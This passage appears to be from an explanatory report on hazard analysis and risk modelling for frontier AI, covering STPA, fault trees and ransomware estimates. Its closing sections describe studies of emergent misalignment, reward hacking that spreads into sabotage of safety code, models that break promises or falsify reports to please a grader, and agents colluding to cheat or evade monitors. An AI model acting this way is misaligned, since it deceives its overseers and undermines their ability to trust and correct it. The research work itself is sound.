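| Executives | Safety team | Set its priorities and powers | Incident reports |
| Safety team | Agent | Halt, restrict or restart it | Warnings from the monitor |
| Agent | Customers' servers | Change settings, install software | Server logs |

In the fourth step the analysts take one instruction at a time. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and for "halt the agent" they might produce these:

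| How the instruction goes wrong | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is doing damage and the team lets it run. |
| Wrongly given | The team halts a harmless agent that is halfway through moving a customer's data, and some of the data disappears. |
| Mistimed | The team halts the agent after it has already done the damage. |
| Wrong duration | The team restarts the agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved. |

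The fifth step asks why, for instance, a team would halt the agent too late. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, list four things that anyone needs in order to control a process: a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the system, and information about its present state. Each of them suggests a reason for delay:

- The team wants to protect customers but is also under pressure to keep a profitable service running.
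- It has no authority to halt the agent if the head of the product objects.
- It believes that watching the agent more closely will be enough.
- The warning is sitting in a queue.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) identified the first three in a study of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential material. In one scenario, staff notice what the agent is doing but delay shutting it down because the company wants urgent work finished. Carlucci and colleagues, who analysed a generic AI developer, also found that a stop command could come too late, either because the warning arrived late or because the company's decision procedure took too long.

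Every component in the FMEA table might work perfectly while all this happened. Testing the alarm weekly wouldn't help if the team heard it and waited. The company would have to decide beforehand who can halt the agent, and make sure this person doesn't need permission from anyone whose bonus depends on the service.

Google had an outage of this general kind in 2021, though no rogue AI was involved. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a program that reduces a service's share of computing power if the service seems not to be using it. The program received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated a share that was far too small. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no warning that the change was coming. The cut then caused a significant outage. The program had processed the figure as its designers intended, so the faults were in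 the figure itself and in the lack of a warning to staff.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked at what AI companies have published about their chains of command. They combined several developers' safety frameworks with other public documents and laws to describe one typical company. The description included someone with authority to widen a model's deployment before an audit, but no one with authority to narrow it. It also included a power to pause a model, but didn't name who held it. Companies may well have filled these gaps internally, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't check.

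A third method in the same paper deals with good arrangements that slowly get worse, which STPA tends to miss. For example, over several months staff might grant a few exceptions to the rules on what an agent may access, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each step may be reasonable, but the same policies govern the agent, the monitor and the reviewers, so all the safeguards weaken together. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure. A list of components or a snapshot of the chain of command is unlikely to show one that develops gradually.

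### Starting from what an AI system can do

STPA treats the AI model as one box in the diagram. Engineers could divide most machines into parts and analyse those too. To assess a power grid, for example, they combine the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that this doesn't work for a neural network. Nobody can yet break one down into parts with separate failure rates, its behaviour can change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

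Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from aerospace and nuclear power for estimating how likely and how severe possible accidents are. They analyze what they call aspects of the system instead of components. A path to harm can begin with any of three aspects: capabilities (such as long-term planning), domain knowledge (such as biology or computer security) and affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act). Assessors follow each path to a harm to individuals, society or the natural world. They can also start with a harm and work backwards.

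They look for hazards with three exercises, which are easy to try on the server agent.

In the first, called bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system and hold everything else constant. Suppose the agent's skills stay the same but the company gives it access to customers' backups. The agent can now destroy both the data and the copies, so granting that access should require its own approval.

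In the second, assessors ask how the agent could do harm through competence or incompetence. A competent agent told to cut costs might delete every server that looked idle, including one that a hospital keeps for emergencies. An incompetent one might misread a setting and delete the wrong server. The two can also combine, as when an agent is excellent at carrying out plans but poor at seeing their consequences. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harmful competence to do more damage than incompetence. They also think it is harder to test for, because the system is succeeding at what it is trying to do.

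The third exercise is to consider capabilities in combination. Knowledge of psychology may be harmless in an agent that can't contact anyone, and email access may be harmless in an agent that writes badly. An agent with both could persuade an employee to approve something.

The number of combinations quickly grows too large to examine them all. With *n* aspects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 aspects would give 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore sample the possibilities. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They provide a taxonomy of hazards to guide the search, but its most detailed entries are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

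This approach catches dangers that arise because the model has changed while everyone's job has stayed the same, which a diagram of the company can miss. Its weakness is that it relies on assessors to judge the "highest plausible level". If they underestimate what next year's model will be able to do, they will stop the exercise too early, and the method has no way to correct them.

### Do these methods find more?

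In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students, most of them new to safety analysis, in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on a different machine each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The researchers then pooled the software safety requirements the groups had found and calculated what share each method contributed.

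| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Students using STPA found about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA but took 23% longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. Some of STPA's advantage may come from the extra time. The scores are percentages of a pooled list of everything the students found, so they don't account for dangers that every group missed. Students found less than half of that list with any single method, which is a good reason to use more than one.

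The evidence from industry is more impressive, but it has no comparison group. Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them at the start would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has since found hundreds of possible failure scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking some weeks of engineers' time. These reports come from people who promote the method inside the company. It is also easier to see how an analysis would have prevented an incident once the incident has happened. Equally good engineers might have found just as many faults in five months using another method.

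There is less evidence on frontier AI. Mylius found technical, human, organisational and operational causes and compared them with an earlier safety argument for the same imagined system. The analysis identified factors that the earlier argument hadn't made explicit, although that argument was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same things, and recommends that AI companies run a trial on a real system and track its costs and results. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and say they haven't confirmed that the problems they identified occur in practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers and researchers have used hazard analysis comparatively little on frontier AI, and that most AI risk standards predate such systems.

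A method can find more problems without finding the important ones. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes an extended version of STPA that covers how developers train a system as well as how it runs. The extended version found hazards that the ordinary one missed, but it was more complex and took longer. A team with a long list of hazards still has to decide which to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their findings because doing so would have required data that only the developers have.

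The evidence is good enough to justify trying these methods at AI companies, but not to justify treating a completed analysis as proof that nothing important is missing.

### Can methods for bounded machines cope with AI?

Critics can reasonably object that an AI agent, unlike a train door, has no fixed design or short list of possible actions. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for systems whose behaviour comes from training.

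The objection is weaker than it looks for decisions such as the halt. The safety team, its powers and its sources of information are no harder to draw than those of an airline. Analysts also don't need to predict the agent's behaviour in detail to ask what would happen if the information about it were false, whether because of a software bug or because the agent was hiding something. Either case might lead to the same requirement, that the decision not rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

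STPA can miss failures in which agents create links that are not in the analysts' diagram. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in separate test environments set up a message board and shared ways to cheat. STPA examines the links that analysts have drawn, and an analyst who believed the environments were separate would have drawn none between the agents. Someone would have had to ask what new links the agents could create, which is closer to how an attacker thinks. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the method they used to study gradual decline. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent trying to evade its monitors.

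Larger catastrophes also require a wider analysis. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control among the losses an analysis might start from. To trace these in full, analysts would have to add governments, markets and rival companies to the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues stopped at the edge of the company because they thought a wider analysis would be too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This makes sense, but their analysis therefore covers the part of a takeover that happens inside a developer and leaves out the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

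Two competent teams may draw different diagrams of the same company and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to record analysts' judgements so that other people can check them. A regulator comparing two AI companies would need to know how much of the difference in findings came from the companies and how much from the analysts.

### The cost, and what AI assistance may change

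The amount of work grows quickly. If a diagram contains 25 instructions, asking the four questions about each produces 100 answers. If half of them describe something dangerous, there are 50 unsafe actions to explain. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for four kinds of cause behind each one: the controller behaves wrongly, it gets wrong information or none, its instruction never arrives, or the thing it controls behaves wrongly. A fairly modest diagram therefore produces 200 scenarios.

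Teaching people to do this is hard too. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, recalls that staff filled a three-day workshop within days of its announcement, but only about half of them came. Most of those who came enjoyed it but didn't try the method on their own systems. The trainers had already built the workshop around an example from Google, because earlier audiences there had found cases such as a crashed Mars probe interesting but irrelevant to their software. An AI company in a hurry would probably have the same difficulty and be less patient about it.

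Mylius replies that a company can start with the one loss it fears most and reuse much of the diagram for later models. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a project that curated training materials on generative AI, which took three people about 50 hours in total. They called their results accurate but not exhaustive. Fifty hours is very little time to spend on working out who can halt a dangerous agent, so the time required is a poor reason to skip the analysis.

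A more serious objection to full coverage is that the work is never finished. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring still reflects the old model. The chain of command may stay the same, but analysts have to revisit every answer that depended on what the old model could do.

AI models could do much of the routine work. Mylius argues that they are better suited to a systematic method than to an open-ended search, because the method divides the job into small tasks and leaves a record that people can check. Carlucci and colleagues have already taken this approach, using one language model to propose scenarios for each unsafe action and a separate instance to sort them into groups. They warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

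*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA's cost, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use, and then applies STPA to the AI tools that might reduce that cost. The hazards include an unlogged request to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. At the server company, if the description wrongly gave the safety team full authority to halt the agent, the analysis could miss one of the main reasons for a late halt. A reviewer would notice the error only if they knew how the company really decides to halt the agent.

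## Can probabilities be attached to the paths on a map?

A team that has finished a hazard analysis may have hundreds of scenarios and no good way to rank them. Probabilities would help, and the arithmetic for combining them is old and fairly simple. With AI, the difficulty is finding a sound basis for the probabilities. The combined result can also be badly wrong if two failures share a cause and the calculation doesn't account for it.

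### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backward from a disaster, known as the top event, to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from one thing going wrong and follows what could happen next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident.

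Take the company that uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers. Suppose the top event is serious damage that nobody stops in time. For this to happen, the agent must start doing something harmful and the attempt to halt it must fail. A fault tree joins these two conditions with an AND gate. The halt can fail because the warning never arrives, because the team hesitates, or because the command misses some copies of the agent. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the formulas are:

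AND gate: P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the agent does something harmful, a 5% chance of a lost warning, a 20% chance of hesitation and a 5% chance of an incomplete halt. With these invented figures:

chance that the halt fails = 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 27.8%

chance of the top event = 0.02 × 0.278 ≈ 0.56% a year

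Analysts then look for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event, but are not enough to cause it if any one of them is prevented. This tree has three, each of which pairs the harmful action with one reason the halt failed. The pair that includes hesitation has a probability of 0.4%, which is most of the total. If the company decided in advance who may halt the agent, and this cut the chance of hesitation to 5%, the yearly risk would fall by about half. A cut set with only one member is especially worrying, because that failure alone can cause the top event.

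An event tree for the same company begins when the agent misbehaves. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch, each conditional on the events before it.

| Warning arrives? | Team acts at once? | Halt reaches every copy? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (5%) | | | The agent carries on until a customer complains. | 5% |
| Yes (95%) | No (20%) | | The agent works for hours while people argue. | 19% |
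| Yes (95%) | Yes (80%) | No (5%) | A few copies keep working. | 3.8% |
| Yes (95%) | Yes (80%) | Yes (95%) | The damage is small. | 72.2% |

The first three rows add up to the 27.8% in the fault tree. The event tree lists them separately, which is useful if a few stray copies would do much less harm than an agent that nobody is watching.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose an AI developer relies on three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm follows only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of one cause that disables all three, such as a model that has learned to look harmless to anything that judges it by its behaviour:

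0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

The risk is now about 51 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the risk only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6%.

In this example the common cause also raises each safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 14.5%, but that accounts for little of the increase in total risk. If the 10% already included the common cause, the total would still be about 5.0%. A developer who tested the safeguards one at a time would then measure a 10% failure rate for each, as in the independent case, and couldn't tell whether the total risk was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

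Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this applies to techniques for aligning AI. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. To see which is closer to the truth, they used arguments to judge whether each of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques.

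Three of the techniques are cheap to add to the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A variant uses another AI, guided by written principles, to do the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai conclude that any of these conditions could defeat all three:

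- AI abilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model applies what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

A company that uses all three techniques is therefore less protected than it might seem. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining techniques that work differently, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which detects and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, doesn't depend on AIs competing with each other. Nobody has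 shown that debate works in practice for a leading general-purpose model, and both techniques could still fail under the last condition on the list.

Two other techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, appear to have the fewest weaknesses. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result. Both would be costly, so Dung and Mai expect competing companies to avoid them. The paper is also inconsistent about some of their weaknesses, including whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion, which makes the overlap among the three cheap techniques the firmer finding.

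Dung and Mai admit that even that finding is a matter of judgement, and it concerns conditions, not probabilities. A condition that defeats every technique adds little risk if it is very unlikely. Nobody has measured the figure that corresponds to the 5% in the example. Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring and other controls meant to limit harm from a model that is already misaligned, although they think these controls are valuable because they work so differently.

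### Early models of an AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. The tree's top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human ability. The branches cover how it could get that far and why people might fail to make it safe or contain it, and the tree also includes actions that could reduce the risk. Barrett and Baum provided a structure for later estimates but did not calculate the risk themselves. With Yampolskiy, they then used the tree to work out where Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two well-known writers on superintelligence, disagreed.

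The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew a wider map. Its 2022 report connected questions such as how suddenly AI will advance, whether training will produce goals that nobody intended, and whether safety research will succeed in time. The answers affect one another, so someone who changes their mind about sudden progress can see which later conclusions should also change. The report focused on this structure and left most of the work of collecting experts' probabilities for later.

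Carlsmith (2022) calculates a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by multiplying six estimates about the period up to 2070. Each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power. | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it. | 80% |
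| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader can also change one figure and keep the rest. Someone now certain of the first claim, for instance, gets about 8%.

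The main objection is that multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of one path, which equals the total risk only if every catastrophe has to pass through all six steps. A separate, independent route with a probability of 5% would raise the total to nearly 10% without changing any of the six estimates. Carlsmith asked about power-seeking AI, so the calculation excludes, for example, a pandemic caused by someone misusing AI.

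Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the report, made a related complaint that dividing an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%. He added that people struggle to fully imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened, so they set the later probabilities too low. Soares's own answers to Carlsmith's questions gave a probability above 77%, while several other reviewers arrived at less than 1%.

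The exercise still has some value despite this disagreement, because reviewers whose totals are that far apart can at least see which steps they differ on. In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander, continuing the MTAIR work, built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model so that people could enter other estimates and see the effect. But the spread is a good reason not to quote 5%, or any other single total, as a measurement.

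### A method for narrower questions

Later researchers have mostly set aside the total risk from AI and asked about particular kinds of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how much extra harm people could do by misusing AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the co-author of the 2017 fault tree.) Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. For cyber attacks, the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack came to 560, so the researchers selected a few that were realistic and important.
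2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each part for attackers who don't use AI, from past cases and statistics.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI able to do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For the second step, they use this formula:

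yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The experts in the fifth step give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers privately. In the simulation, a computer picks a random value for each part from one expert's range, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of totals shows how uncertain the experts are.

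To check the third step, Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the set to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person working in cybersecurity, where there is plenty of past experience to draw on.

The method leaves out some of the same things as Carlsmith's. Models like this often include a term for routes nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't covered every path. They recommend representing a shared influence, such as an attacker's skill, as a common cause of several steps, but they decided against more advanced techniques for correlations whose cause is unknown.

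### One result: ransomware against small companies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In one, organised gangs steal data from small and medium-sized companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the researchers' best estimates for the steps that could fail were:

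| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator powers | 70% |
| Find other machines and files | 85% |
| Spread through the network | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Control the attack remotely | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Lock the files and disable recovery | 80% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but all of them succeed together only 6.4% of the time. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million of harm, the formula gives roughly $102 million of harm a year.

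In the simulation, the most likely yearly harm from gangs using the best AI of October 2025 was $103 million, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Comparing $103 million with $102 million doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because the first number is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. When Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way, they found that AI increased the harm in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

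Even the wide range leaves out some of the disagreement. The range comes from simulated experts, copies of a language model told to answer as cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The researchers approached 43 human specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked only on this scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes as much as 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total harm far more, in some comparisons over ten times as much.

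AI appeared to reduce the harm in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from the calculation itself. The ranges for attacks without AI stretched far upward, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Anyone who saw only the final figures could mistake this for evidence about how AI affects attackers.

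Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### What the numbers are good for

Even rough numbers allow comparisons that words don't. A company can ask whether an extra hour's delay in halting an agent matters more than an unreliable alarm, and a government can compare AI-assisted fraud with other dangers or with a limit on acceptable risk. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Almost any result would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the harm from some kind of attack, but if researchers predict a tenfold increase and yearly losses barely change, something in their model needs correcting.

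Insurers need numbers too, and Carpenter's proposal that they price AI disasters depends on two of them. The first is the cost of a given disaster. An insurer can estimate this without knowing how likely the disaster is, and use it to check whether it could pay the claims. To set a premium, it also needs the probability:

premium ≈ probability × loss + a margin for costs and uncertainty

Suppose a botnet like the one Amodei fears would cause $300 billion of insured damage. The first part of the premium would be $3 billion if the probability is 1% a year, but $300 million if it is 0.1%. What insurers charge would therefore depend on an argument about a probability that nobody can measure.

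The ransomware result also shows why the most likely loss is a poor basis for premiums. Premiums have to cover the average loss, which can be much higher. If the simulated losses roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that insurers often use, then a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion implies an average of about $450 million. An insurer that based its premiums on the most likely figure, $103 million, would collect less than a quarter of what it needed.

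Claims would soon show that ransomware insurance was mispriced, but the price of insurance against a disaster that has never happened could be wrong for decades without anybody noticing. For the worst outcomes, nobody would survive to make a claim. Pricing is therefore most useful for disasters that are large but survivable. Even then, much of its value may come from making insurers describe the disaster in detail and ask their customers what protection they have.

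Researchers can also use a model to find which estimate is most worth improving. In the ransomware table, the researchers' range for running malicious code was 20% to 90%. Moving the estimate from the bottom of that range to the top, with the others unchanged, raises the chance of a successful attack from 2.6% to 11.5%. Their range for finding other machines and files was 70% to 95%, which only moves the result from 5.3% to 7.1%, so better evidence about running malicious code would help much more. Across the nine scenarios, however, none of the four main parts of the formula accounted for most of the uncertainty, so there was no single part for researchers to focus on.

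### The danger of false precision

Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and several others who build these models, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems. A prominent one is that most current models assume their estimates are independent, which "is rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the steps of an attack become easier together. Correcting for this is hard because somebody has to guess each correlation, and the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of estimates, from 10 pairs with five estimates to 45 with ten.

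A total built from a few scenarios is also probably too low, because nobody can model them all, and there is no agreed test for when enough have been included. Most models describe one moment, but attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Estimating how much AI adds to the risk will also become harder, because attackers who don't use it will be difficult to find for comparison.

Jackson and colleagues regard validation as one of the least developed parts of the work. Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records. Modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record, and their work aims to prevent the events that would provide one. Without that check, extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Participants doubted that the available evidence justified very complex models. They suggested combining many weak sources of evidence instead, to get estimates that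 are correct to at least the nearest order of magnitude.

The ransomware study shows how a number can look better founded than it is. The researchers needed a measure of AI ability for each part of the scenario. For the ransom negotiation, they used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They acknowledged that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either of their benchmarks. The final figure still depends on that link, along with many stronger ones, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which links are weak.

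Test scores can also bias many estimates at once. If an AI hides some of its abilities during testing, or the testers don't try hard enough to bring them out, every estimate that relies on the scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the results more than any other single estimate does. Using language models as the experts raises a similar concern, because they are closely related to the systems being assessed. A range drawn from experts' answers also doesn't include the chance that the whole risk model is wrong.

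The case against numbers is therefore strong when someone wants to show that a risk is below a fixed limit, because an estimate that is probably too low can't show that. It is weaker when someone wants to choose between safeguards. Two models' estimates of yearly damage can differ by a factor of ten and still imply that the same safeguard would prevent more damage. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. Wisakanto and colleagues more simply place likelihood and severity in broad bands covering whole orders of magnitude, so that nobody takes the difference between 4% and 5% seriously.

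Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. The researchers would like the same for AI, but nobody can yet offer such guarantees because the inner workings of AI systems are so poorly understood.

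Researchers can still test some of the links one at a time. In an uplift study, for instance, they compare how well novices do at a hacking challenge with and without an AI model's help. If they had estimated that AI would double the novices' success rate, but it rose by a tenth, they would know which number in their risk model to change without waiting for a real attack.

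## Which failures can be produced and studied in the laboratory?

Uplift studies test what people can do with a model's help. To learn what a model might do on its own, researchers can try to produce a failure on purpose by giving a model a flaw and studying it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

The work has four steps, and each adds something different to a failure map:

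1. Researchers take a predicted failure and create conditions that should produce it. If it appears, the map can list it as something that happens.
2. They change one condition at a time and keep a comparison group. This identifies the causes.
3. They count how often the failure appears, which gives a frequency for those conditions.
4. They try to remove it, then check whether it returns in situations the remedy wasn't designed for. This tests a barrier.

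A negative result is worth less, because the researchers may simply have chosen the wrong conditions.

### Emergent misalignment

One of the best-known model organisms was discovered by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by recommending that AI enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

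In the comparison groups, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Bad code alone was therefore not enough. It also mattered whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone, which a developer would miss by screening training data only for faulty code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, among other data, including models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour by training on just a few hundred harmless examples.

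Many developers train models on tasks with loopholes, though hardly any would deliberately train one on sabotaged code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research.

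One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with disobedience. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial fix and cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models still generalised in undesirable ways.

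### Models that learn to please their grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell these two models apart by watching them.

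Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader prefers a certain style of code and the company's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

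gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The two preferences had to conflict because, when the documents described only one authority, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Each had a known master: the grader, the users or the leadership. To build each one, they told the model to act for that master, kept the attempts in which it did, removed any mention of the instruction from its reasoning, and trained it on the result. The method mostly identified the right master, but the organism built to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tests.

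They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
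|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The first set of documents made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high as the second set did for the early snapshot, and about 68 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The comparison group is a set of conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gaps in those conflicts changed comparatively little during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader grew. This is good evidence that the growth didn't happen simply because later snapshots absorbed the documents better.

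The growth was clear in only two of the four main sets of tests and mixed in the others, and all four involved programming. The percentages also don't describe the o3 that customers used, because these snapshots had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised this kind of test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

The finding affects how much people mapping failures can rely on a good test result. If a model keeps its promises because it thinks someone is grading its honesty, its test record provides little evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading, or when the grader wants something else.

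### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a failure that no test of a single agent could reveal. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

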